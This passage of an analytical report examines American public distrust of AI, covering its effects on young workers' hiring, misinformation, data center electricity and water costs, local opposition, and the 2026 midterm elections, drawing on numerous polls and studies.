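AI has also created jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centers is 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Subtracting the 208,000 from this estimate would not give a reliable net gain, because the 208,000 counts announcements and Goldman's figure comes from a model. The building jobs also end when the data center is finished, and few laid-off graphic designers can become electricians. As of June, Goldman estimated that the net effect was a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects most.

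The overall labor market shows no sign of mass layoffs, and the evidence does not support the belief that AI has already put millions of Americans out of work. In early November, the four-week average of new unemployment claims was 195,000, the lowest on record. The Yale Budget Lab, a research center, compared occupations with high and low exposure to AI and found no significant changes in the mix of jobs or the length of unemployment through March 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

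### Young people who don't get hired

The better evidence of harm is about people companies never hired. Hiring has been weak, at 3.4% of payrolls in September, and payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment.

The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, split them into five groups, and followed employment in each from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

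Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10%. For every 100 young workers they had in 2022, the exposed occupations would have had 110 if they had kept pace with the others, but they had 89. The economists therefore put young employment in exposed jobs 19% below where it would have been. About half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so the figure does not mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs.

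Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Most of the change comes from companies hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals or resignations. The declines are largest in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. One possible reason is that AI is good at knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer.

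All of this fits the idea that AI is the cause, but the economists don't claim to have proved it. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of their results, lists several reasons for caution: some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for remote work and rising interest rates, and it has grown from 15% to 19% in about a year.

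Other researchers have looked for the same pattern elsewhere, with mixed results. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used national household survey data through September 2026. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell by roughly 12 or 13% relative to other jobs and to older workers, but hardly changed in absolute terms.

The strongest objection comes from job postings. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) compared postings for occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Postings for highly exposed occupations fell behind, but the decline began before ChatGPT came out, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. Junior and senior postings in those occupations also moved in parallel. If AI were gradually replacing beginners, the gap should have kept growing, and junior postings should have fallen further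 than senior ones.

Job postings are a less reliable guide to hiring than payroll records, though, because an advertised job may never be filled. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to advertise more jobs they have little intention of filling.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people who hadn't been to college. The result held even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one as unemployed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the ADP results. A graduate who would have become a programmer in 2021 may now manage a shop. Fairlie and Wu would count this person as employed, while the ADP data would show one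 fewer young programmer.

Young people's difficulties also have other possible explanations. According to Axios, economists at the New York Fed argue that remote work has contributed and that AI may become more important later. A general slowdown in hiring also hurts beginners most, because they are looking for a first job. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) mentions research arguing that some estimates of AI's effect on entry-level jobs may partly reflect such a slowdown.

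AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office occupations, though how much is still uncertain. Quinnipiac asked about job opportunities, which describes this effect better than "layoffs" would. Generation Z, the most pessimistic group in the poll, also has the most evidence for its view.

Most of the worry is about the future, so current data can't refute it. One Goldman economist estimated in October that up to 9% of workers could be displaced during the transition to AI. Goldman expects the larger effects to begin after 2027 and to accelerate in a recession, because routine jobs such as clerical work have disappeared mainly during recessions and not come back. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within one to five years. Unemployment hasn't come close to that level, but most of the five-year period remains.

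### Misinformation

AI can spread false information in two main ways. People can use it to make fake videos, voices and articles much more cheaply than before, and chatbots can give wrong answers that nobody intended. Convincing fakes also make it easier for someone caught on a real recording to claim it is fake.

The public is less pessimistic about AI's effect on misinformation than about its effect on jobs. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), funded by the nonprofit USAFacts, is based on interviews with 1,036 adults between July 29 and August 10, when Veleonis released its survey. It found that 34% thought AI would make it harder to know what information about the government is true, 22% thought it would make this easier, and 43% expected neither. While 35% expected AI to make it harder to correct false information before it spreads widely, 23% expected it to make this easier.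 But 46% expected AI to help them understand complicated information, and only 22% expected it to make this harder.

Trust in what chatbots produce is low but rising. About half of adults (49%) were not very or not at all confident that information from AI is reliable, down from 64% in 2024. Over the same period, the share who get information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day rose from 6% to 11%. Only 7% trusted such information a great deal or quite a bit. Adults were about as skeptical of chatbots as of debates between political candidates, with 41% saying chatbots' answers were rarely or never based on facts and 44% saying the same of the debates.

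Whether 49% is too many or too few doubters depends on how often chatbots are wrong, which varies by question. A chatbot that explains photosynthesis correctly every time may still get a small county's voter registration deadline wrong. Even at a 5% error rate, someone who asks ten questions a day will get a wrong answer every other day on average. The harm depends on whether they notice, and AP-NORC found that 42% of adults have difficulty verifying whether AI-generated information is accurate, while 20% find it easy.

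This suggests that distrusting chatbots is sensible, at least on subjects where people can't check the answer. Checking without AI may also be hard. To find out whether election news is true, 37% of adults go first to an internet search and only 4% to a chatbot, but search engines now often put an AI-generated summary above the results.

On fake videos, Quinnipiac asked about something closer to actual harm. It found that 28% of American adults said they had shared a video that they later learned was AI-generated. The true share is probably higher, because people who never found out would have answered no. The result suggests that AI videos fool many people, but the question also covers harmless clips, so we can't tell how many people were misled about anything important. Some people may be worrying too little, since 56% were confident that they could tell a fake video from a real one.

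The fear that fakes will decide elections needs much more evidence. A fake has to reach voters, convince them, and change what they do. If a fake video reached 10% of voters, a fifth of those believed it, and 5% of the believers changed their vote, it would change one vote in a thousand, which could decide a very close race but few others. The real rates would vary widely between cases, and polls about people's worries don't measure them.

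Public concern about foreign interference has hardly changed since 2020, though the tools for making fakes have improved greatly. In AP-NORC's 2026 poll, 41% were extremely or very concerned that foreign governments would influence the news and information Americans see before the midterms. The figure was 40% in 2024 and 45% in 2020, before the current tools existed.

The evidence that fakes have made people doubt real recordings is also weak. In 2026, 29% of adults said that seeing a photograph or video of something would make them extremely or very likely to consider it factual, down from 34% in 2020. With samples of about 1,000 people, chance could explain a fall of that size. Most Americans still want rules for AI-generated images and audio in political ads. Quinnipiac found that 38% would ban them and another 45% would require advertisers to disclose them.

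### Electricity bills

The share of people who say they worry about electricity bills depends heavily on the question. In July 2026, Morning Consult asked 2,202 registered voters how concerned they were about data centers increasing bills for families and small businesses. 77% were concerned, including 53% who were very concerned. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants stronger safeguards on AI, published the results. In the same month, America Is All In (2026), a climate coalition, asked people to choose their top three concerns about data centers. Utility costs came first, but only 38% chose them.

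Answers also depend on whether pollsters ask about AI or data centers. Jobs rank far above bills in polls about AI, but E&E News reported on a poll about data centers in which electricity prices and blackouts ranked above job losses. The exception was people aged 18 to 24, 30% of whom named job losses as a top concern. If the August survey asked about data centers, utility costs probably looked more important than they would have if it had asked about AI.

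In a March 2026 Center Square poll, about a third of voters already blamed data centers for higher electricity costs, according to the pollster's estimate in the Black Belt News Network. Whether they are right may depend on where they live, because a new data center can raise or lower other people's bills.

A household's electricity bill pays for fuel, power plants, long-distance transmission lines and local wires. Most of the non-fuel costs are fixed, so the utility has to recover them however much electricity it sells. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours. It has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs, before fuel. Then a new data center starts using 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or about 285 megawatts around the clock. The table shows what might happen to the bill of a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours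 a year.

| Situation | Fixed costs to recover | Electricity that shares them | Price per kWh | Household's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1.0 billion | 10 billion kWh | 10.0 cents | $1,000 |
| The data center uses spare capacity | $1.0 billion | 12.5 billion kWh | 8.0 cents | $800 |
| It requires $400 million a year in new equipment, and all customers share the cost | $1.4 billion | 12.5 billion kWh | 11.2 cents | $1,120 |
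| It pays that $400 million itself, plus $100 million toward the old costs | $0.9 billion from other customers | 10 billion kWh | 9.0 cents | $900 |

The utility builds the same equipment in the third and fourth cases, but the household's bill differs by $220 because the regulator divided the cost differently. State regulators usually sort customers into classes, such as households, shops and large industrial users, and decide how much each class must pay. They can also put data centers in a separate class and require them to pay a minimum amount for many years. Without such a guarantee, the remaining customers would have to pay for a power plant built for a data center that closes early or never opens.

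Capacity prices can raise electricity bills even if nothing new is built. In some regions, the grid operator pays power plants to be available during peak demand, in addition to paying for the electricity they produce, and sets the price for that availability in an auction. When supply is tight, a small increase in expected demand can raise this price a lot, and the new price applies to everyone.

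Suppose a region spends $5 billion a year on capacity, and data centers add 3% to demand. If the shortage doubles the price, the total rises to $10.3 billion. The data centers pay $0.3 billion of that, and the other customers pay $10 billion, twice as much as before, although they use no more electricity. High prices should eventually encourage companies to build more power plants, which would lower the price, but that takes years.

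PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, has such an auction. Its customers also share the cost of transmission lines. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, examined projects approved in 2024 in seven PJM states. It found 130 whose only purpose was to connect private data centers to the grid, at a combined cost of about $4.3 billion. According to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), more than 95% of that cost went into general transmission charges, which all retail customers pay, instead of being billed to the companies that requested the connections.

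As a rough estimate, suppose the grid companies recover 12% of the $4.1 billion each year, or about $490 million, to cover repayment, profit and upkeep. If 25 million households together pay 40% of that, each pays about $8 a year, a small part of an electric bill. But this covers only the connections approved in a single year. If regulators approved as many every year for ten years, the annual charge would approach $80. Customers would also have to pay for any increase in capacity prices.

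According to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*, the Trump administration had large technology companies sign a "ratepayer protection pledge" to secure their own power. How much this helps other customers depends on how the companies get that power. A company that builds a new plant next to its data center adds supply. If it signs a contract with an existing plant instead, other customers lose that supply and may have to buy more expensive power. Even a company with its own plant may need new transmission lines for backup.

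The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports that only 15% of voters think the companies' voluntary commitment is enough, while 61% want Congress to make it binding. In a poll for AP-NORC and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, most Republicans and most Democrats supported requiring data centers to pay for grid upgrades.

The evidence therefore supports concern about bills in places like PJM, where households already pay for connections that serve only data centers. But a new data center won't necessarily raise bills, and it could save its neighbors money in an area with spare power plants and a strict regulator.

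### Water

Water worries fewer people than electricity does. In the America Is All In survey, 27% named the strain on local water supplies among their top three concerns about data centers, 11 points below the share who named utility costs. Quinnipiac found that among people who opposed a data center in their community, 64% cited water use as a reason and 72% cited electricity costs.

For their September poll, AP-NORC and the Energy Policy Institute interviewed 3,424 adults in July 2026, some from a probability panel and some from an opt-in panel. Labow (2026) reports in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* that most were at least somewhat concerned about data centers' possible effects on local electricity prices, water supplies and power outages. About half also thought data centers would be at least somewhat beneficial for technology and jobs.

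The share who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% in 2025 to 53%. Among people under 30, it rose from 38% to 60%, which moved them from average to the most concerned age group. The 2025 figures come from an earlier EPIC poll, in which Americans were more concerned about AI's environmental impact than about that of the other industries in the survey.

Data centers need water because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and evaporating water is a cheap way to remove it. Each gallon that evaporates carries away about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a data center that got rid of all its heat this way would need about 0.4 gallons per kilowatt-hour of electricity. At a steady 100 megawatts, that comes to a little under a million gallons a day, about as much as 12,000 people use at home at 80 gallons each.

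Many data centers use far less water. In a cool climate, outside air can do much of the cooling. Other data centers circulate the same water through sealed pipes and cool it with fans, as a car radiator does. But the fans and chillers use more electricity, especially on hot days, so saving water this way may put more strain on the grid. Voters who object to both high bills and heavy water use may have to accept more of one to reduce the other.

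Producing the electricity can also use water. Coal, nuclear and many gas plants boil water to drive turbines and use more for cooling. A coal or nuclear plant with cooling towers can evaporate as much water per kilowatt-hour as a data center cooled entirely by evaporation. Wind turbines and solar panels use almost none. A company can therefore accurately report very low water use at its own site while its power supplier uses a great deal, often from a different river than the one near the data center and perhaps in another state.

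Nationally, data centers use little water on site. The Washington Examiner puts data center power demand in 2024 at about 34.7 gigawatts. Even if all of that demand had been in the United States, and evaporation had removed all the heat, data centers would have used about 330 million gallons of water a day. That is roughly one gallon per American per day, compared with about 80 gallons used at home. Demand has grown since 2024, and water for power plants would add to the total, but these numbers still fall well short of supporting fears that AI will cause a national water shortage.

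Local effects can be much larger. A million gallons a day would hardly matter to a city on the Great Lakes, but it could be a serious problem for a dry town of 12,000 people, where it would be as much water as all the households use. Data centers that cool with evaporation also need the most water on the hottest days, when reservoirs are often low and people are watering lawns and crops. If the town has to drill new wells or build a bigger treatment plant, water bills may rise for the same reason that electricity bills do.

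Opinions about water also change easily. The Rainey Center told voters that modern data centers recycle their water and reuse it for up to a decade, and net support for data centers rose by 31 points, the center's strongest result in three waves of polling. The statement could be true of a data center cooled with sealed pipes and fans, but it would be misleading about one that relies on evaporation, because evaporated water can't be reused. Voters couldn't learn from the statement which kind a company wanted to build near them.

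Residents might struggle to find out how a data center would affect their area. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts* poll, 35% of adults said it was difficult to get information about the impact of data centers in their area, and 24% said it was easy. Few people could judge the risk to their town without knowing a data center's type of cooling, its water use on a hot day and the source of its water.

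## Whether public distrust slows AI companies down

The title of the August press release, *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust*, implies that companies that expand before people trust them may find it hard to keep expanding. AI companies need customers who pay for their products, towns that accept their data centers, and laws that let them develop new models quickly. Customers, towns and legislators can all refuse, and they are presumably more likely to if they distrust the companies.

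People often put up with companies they distrust, though. A voter who chose "None of these" in August but pays for a chatbot every month has not cost the industry any revenue.

### Customers who distrust the companies

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", and only 3% had a lot. Yet many of Caliber's respondents used AI often, and in AP-NORC's polls the share of adults who ask chatbots about the government every day has nearly doubled since 2024. Morning Consult found that distrust of AI grew over part of the same period.

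Many people use AI but distrust the companies behind it. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) describes a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October. In that survey, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society when developing data centers. Most daily AI users gave the same answer.

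The survey gives little sign that distrust keeps many people away from AI. If it did, people who never use AI should be the most critical, but 76% of them thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI and data centers, compared with 73% of daily users. The figure was highest, at 84%, among people who use AI less than once a month. This is only a rough test, because someone can want more regulation without distrusting the companies, and some non-users may never have thought much about AI.

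No good evidence shows that distrust lowers use or spending. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and check whether those who lost trust then canceled subscriptions or used chatbots less. Sales figures can't settle the question, because rapid growth can hide the loss of customers. Suppose a company with 100 customers would have had 160 a year later, but distrust put off one in ten of them. It would have 144 customers, which is still growth of 44%.

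### Opposition to data centers

The clearest evidence that the public can slow AI companies down comes from data center construction. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, counts projects that run into local opposition. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025.

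In the second quarter, they blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). That was a large drop, but the 45 were still more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

These totals probably overstate how much construction the companies lost. A project that resumes after three months counts the same as one the developer abandons, and a project that stays on hold for two quarters may count twice. Data Center Watch looks for opposition, so it may notice a disputed project sooner than an undisputed one. It also sells a detailed version of its findings, and large numbers help sell it.

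The number of opposition groups may be leveling off. It more than doubled in the first quarter, to 833 (Stan, 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*), but rose only to 843 in the second. Existing groups may still have gained members. One petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter.

A company can have some data center projects blocked and still get the computing power it needs. If it needs ten data centers and proposes fifteen, it can lose five. It will have wasted money on land, lawyers and engineering, and the remaining sites may be more expensive or farther from its customers. The damage becomes serious when too few acceptable sites are left, or when delays last long enough for a competitor to get ahead.

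### Whether the opposition comes from distrust

Many people would object to a noisy industrial building near their home even if they trusted its owner. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. The companies are the same in all three cases, so distrust of them can't explain the 25-point rise in opposition from the country to the voter's own town. The rise probably comes from the prospect of living with the effects.

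People mostly give practical reasons for their views on data centers. In August, survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked Americans to explain those views in their own words. They reported in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) that 28% mentioned environmental harm and 15% mentioned quality of life. In a national survey by the polling firm TrueDot, the leading worry about data centers was higher electricity bills, at 23%, compared with 15% for harms from AI itself.

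Distrust can still make practical worries harder to resolve. A company's promise to pay for new power lines and use little water may settle some residents' objections, but residents who distrust the company will assume the promise is worthless. Some opponents also worry about the companies themselves. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard people in focus groups wonder whether data centers would help technology companies collect more of their personal information (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

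Some people in the industry think developers could avoid much of the opposition to data centers by talking to residents earlier. Broadband Breakfast's *PR Push Seen as Key to Overcoming Data Center Opposition* (2026) reports that Parker Slaybaugh, a public affairs executive, told an industry conference in April that developers should poll residents and adapt their message to residents' concerns before announcing a project. Slaybaugh said they should then offer benefits, such as money for a school or fire station, and stay involved in the town after they get their permits.

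Slaybaugh's example was Port Washington, Wisconsin, where the developer Vantage had asked neighborhoods about their priorities and offered free car washes to people affected by construction dust. That same month, residents approved a referendum requiring a public vote on certain large development incentives. The example is poor evidence that outreach wins trust, though opposition might have been stronger without the outreach. Slaybaugh's firm works in public affairs, so it would benefit if developers took the advice.

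Outreach is more likely to work if residents can change the project. A developer that polls a town only to choose its slogans may confirm residents' suspicion that it isn't listening. In TrueDot's survey, 28% of voters said politicians not listening affected their vote, more than the 23% who named the data centers.

### Local votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centers. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker built by Lundry, lists 47, and the side in favor of restrictions won 46 of them. Ballotpedia lists 41, of which that side won 40. The totals depend on what each list includes. The tracker includes general rules on public votes if their authors meant them to stop a data center, and Ballotpedia includes a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage.

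Ohio had 21 of the measures. Towns such as Piqua and Urbana banned data centers outright, while others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Wilmington voters overturned the rezoning of about 546 acres by roughly 80%, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

Across all 47 measures, 73% of about 260,000 votes went to the restrictive side. This is close to the 76% of voters nationally who told the NBC News exit poll that they opposed a data center in their community, so people seem to mean what they tell pollsters. But many of the towns that voted had an active dispute over a data center, which makes them atypical, and ten of the measures were only advisory.

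The results also depended on what the measure would do. The restrictive side averaged 79% in votes on a specific project, but 51% in votes on procedural rules that didn't mention data centers. Its only defeat was on a procedural rule in Harwood, North Dakota. About three-quarters of the 430 voters there opposed requiring large industrial projects to go through an outside review and a public hearing first.

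### Support for regulation and what becomes law

Quinnipiac found in September that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. The question is better than most because it includes a tradeoff. On the pace of development, 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

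Support for regulation crosses party lines. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The figures for data centers were almost identical, at 88% and 69%.

Voters are much less sure who should write the rules. In March 2026, NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters which party was better at dealing with AI. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 20% chose the Republicans and 19% the Democrats, while 24% saw little difference and 33% thought neither party was good enough. Rejecting both parties was the most common answer but fell short of a majority, as may also have happened with "None of these" in August. In November, voters who rejected both parties on AI still had to vote for one of them, back a minor party or stay at home.

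Distrust of the government also complicates the demand for regulation. In the University of Southern California survey, 59% did not trust the national government at all on data centers, so many people evidently want stricter rules from an institution they don't trust. They might support regulation in principle but suspect that the industry wrote any particular bill.

Popular ideas about data centers have so far often failed to become law. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and statewide moratoriums were proposed in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to ban new data centers. South Dakota did pass two laws that put new requirements on large data centers.

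Congress considered a Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have stopped utilities from charging households and small businesses for grid upgrades that data centers need. The bill failed, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Yet most voters in the Rainey Center's poll wanted Congress to make the companies' own pledge on power costs binding.

A popular rule can fail because its supporters care more about other issues, while the companies it affects care about it a great deal and can pay lobbyists. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025. Its affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties.

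Even a rule that passes may not slow the companies down. If developers had to pay for the grid upgrades their data centers need, each data center would cost more, but residents would have one less reason to oppose it, so developers might get permits faster. Safety standards might likewise delay some releases but make customers more willing to buy the products.

### Whether AI decided votes in the midterms

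Democrats won control of Congress in November after a campaign in which data centers were a prominent issue. It is hard to tell whether the issue changed many votes, because survey results differ widely depending on the question. The figures in the table come from Lundry, except those from two polls. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported NBC's October poll, and Buchanan described Cygnal's poll at an event that Mills covered.

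| Survey | Answer | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, first half of the sample | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, second half of the sample | Data centers influenced their vote, after a yes-or-no question | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" | About 25% |
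| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were crucial | 23% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centers were the country's most important issue | 3% |
| TrueDot | Data centers were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI was what drove their vote | 1% |

TrueDot's experiment explains part of the disagreement. The firm surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October and randomly split them into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked "how much" only if they said yes. The share who reported an influence was 24 points lower in the second half, far more than chance could explain. Asking "how much" first seems to encourage people to report some influence.

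OpenAI paid for TrueDot's survey and benefits if politicians believe that data centers don't decide elections. But NBC's independent October poll also found 3%, and random assignment protects the experiment from most of the ways a sponsor could bias it.

Other issues mattered more to voters. In NBC's exit poll, about nine in ten called government corruption and the cost of living crucial or major factors. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

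Data centers may have influenced votes as part of these larger issues. Lundry calls November an affordability election in which data centers were the part voters could see. A voter who blames a data center for a high electricity bill might name the cost of living as their main issue and so not be counted in the 3%. The number of such voters is unknown, and many people's bills had gone up for other reasons.

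An issue that few voters rank first can still decide a close race. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after running ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Brown would have lost that lead if 2.5% of voters had switched to Husted. If the national figures applied in Ohio, data centers would have decided the race only if more than four in five of the voters who ranked the issue first had switched to Brown because of it, which is very unlikely, or if one in nine of the 23% who called it crucial had done so.

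The candidates' results are inconclusive. Newsweek rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters". That would be informative only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats. On average, Republicans in Congress leaned toward the booster end on data centers, so many of the winners probably had similar ratings. Reason reported that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than other Democrats. But candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, which may have made the ads less effective. Campaigns also buy more ads in close races, where even a good candidate wins narrowly.

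Party loyalty also limited the effect. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most opponents of a local data center voted for Democrats. But Democrats were more likely to oppose one to begin with, and most of the 62% of Republicans who opposed one still voted Republican. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a Hart Research poll for Climate Power in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. Voters can prefer one party's position on an issue and still vote for the other party.

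Data centers were therefore probably a minor influence on the national result, although they may have decided a few close races.

### How much distrust matters to the companies

People who think that distrust matters little can point to this low ranking and to the continued use of AI. They can add that customers who distrust every AI company have no rival to switch to and can only stop using AI. At work even that may be impossible, because the employer chooses the software. A company could therefore lose more customers over its own scandal, when they can switch to a rival, than over general distrust of the industry.

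But people who can't act on their distrust as customers may act on it as residents. A few hundred local voters can delay a project worth more than a billion dollars, even if AI isn't a national priority. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, voters adopted zoning to gain a say over a data center planned at an old power plant. The measure passed by around 40 votes, with 627 people voting.

Politicians may also respond before an issue decides an election. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, noted that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both grew more skeptical of data centers as Election Day approached. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI political groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. Candidates may therefore worry less now about opposing the industry.

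The strongest reason to think distrust will matter much more is that opposition could spread from towns to whole states. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three states where developers are especially active. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa had promised to halt new approvals. A company that loses a site in one town can try another, but a halt across several large states would leave it far fewer places to build.

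Campaign promises may not become law, though, and governors also want jobs and tax revenue. Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, thought a national ban would be a mistake because some parts of the country want economic development. Companies can also overcome some opposition without winning trust, by paying for power lines or lowering local taxes.

It is also unclear how much of the opposition would disappear if people trusted AI companies. Researchers could test this by comparing similar projects by companies with different trust ratings. Google's Gemini has much better ratings than Meta AI, so if towns blocked Google's data centers as often as Meta's, trust would seem to matter less than noise, water and electricity bills. The comparison would work only where residents knew who would use the building, and most residents have probably never heard of many of the developers,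 such as Vantage.
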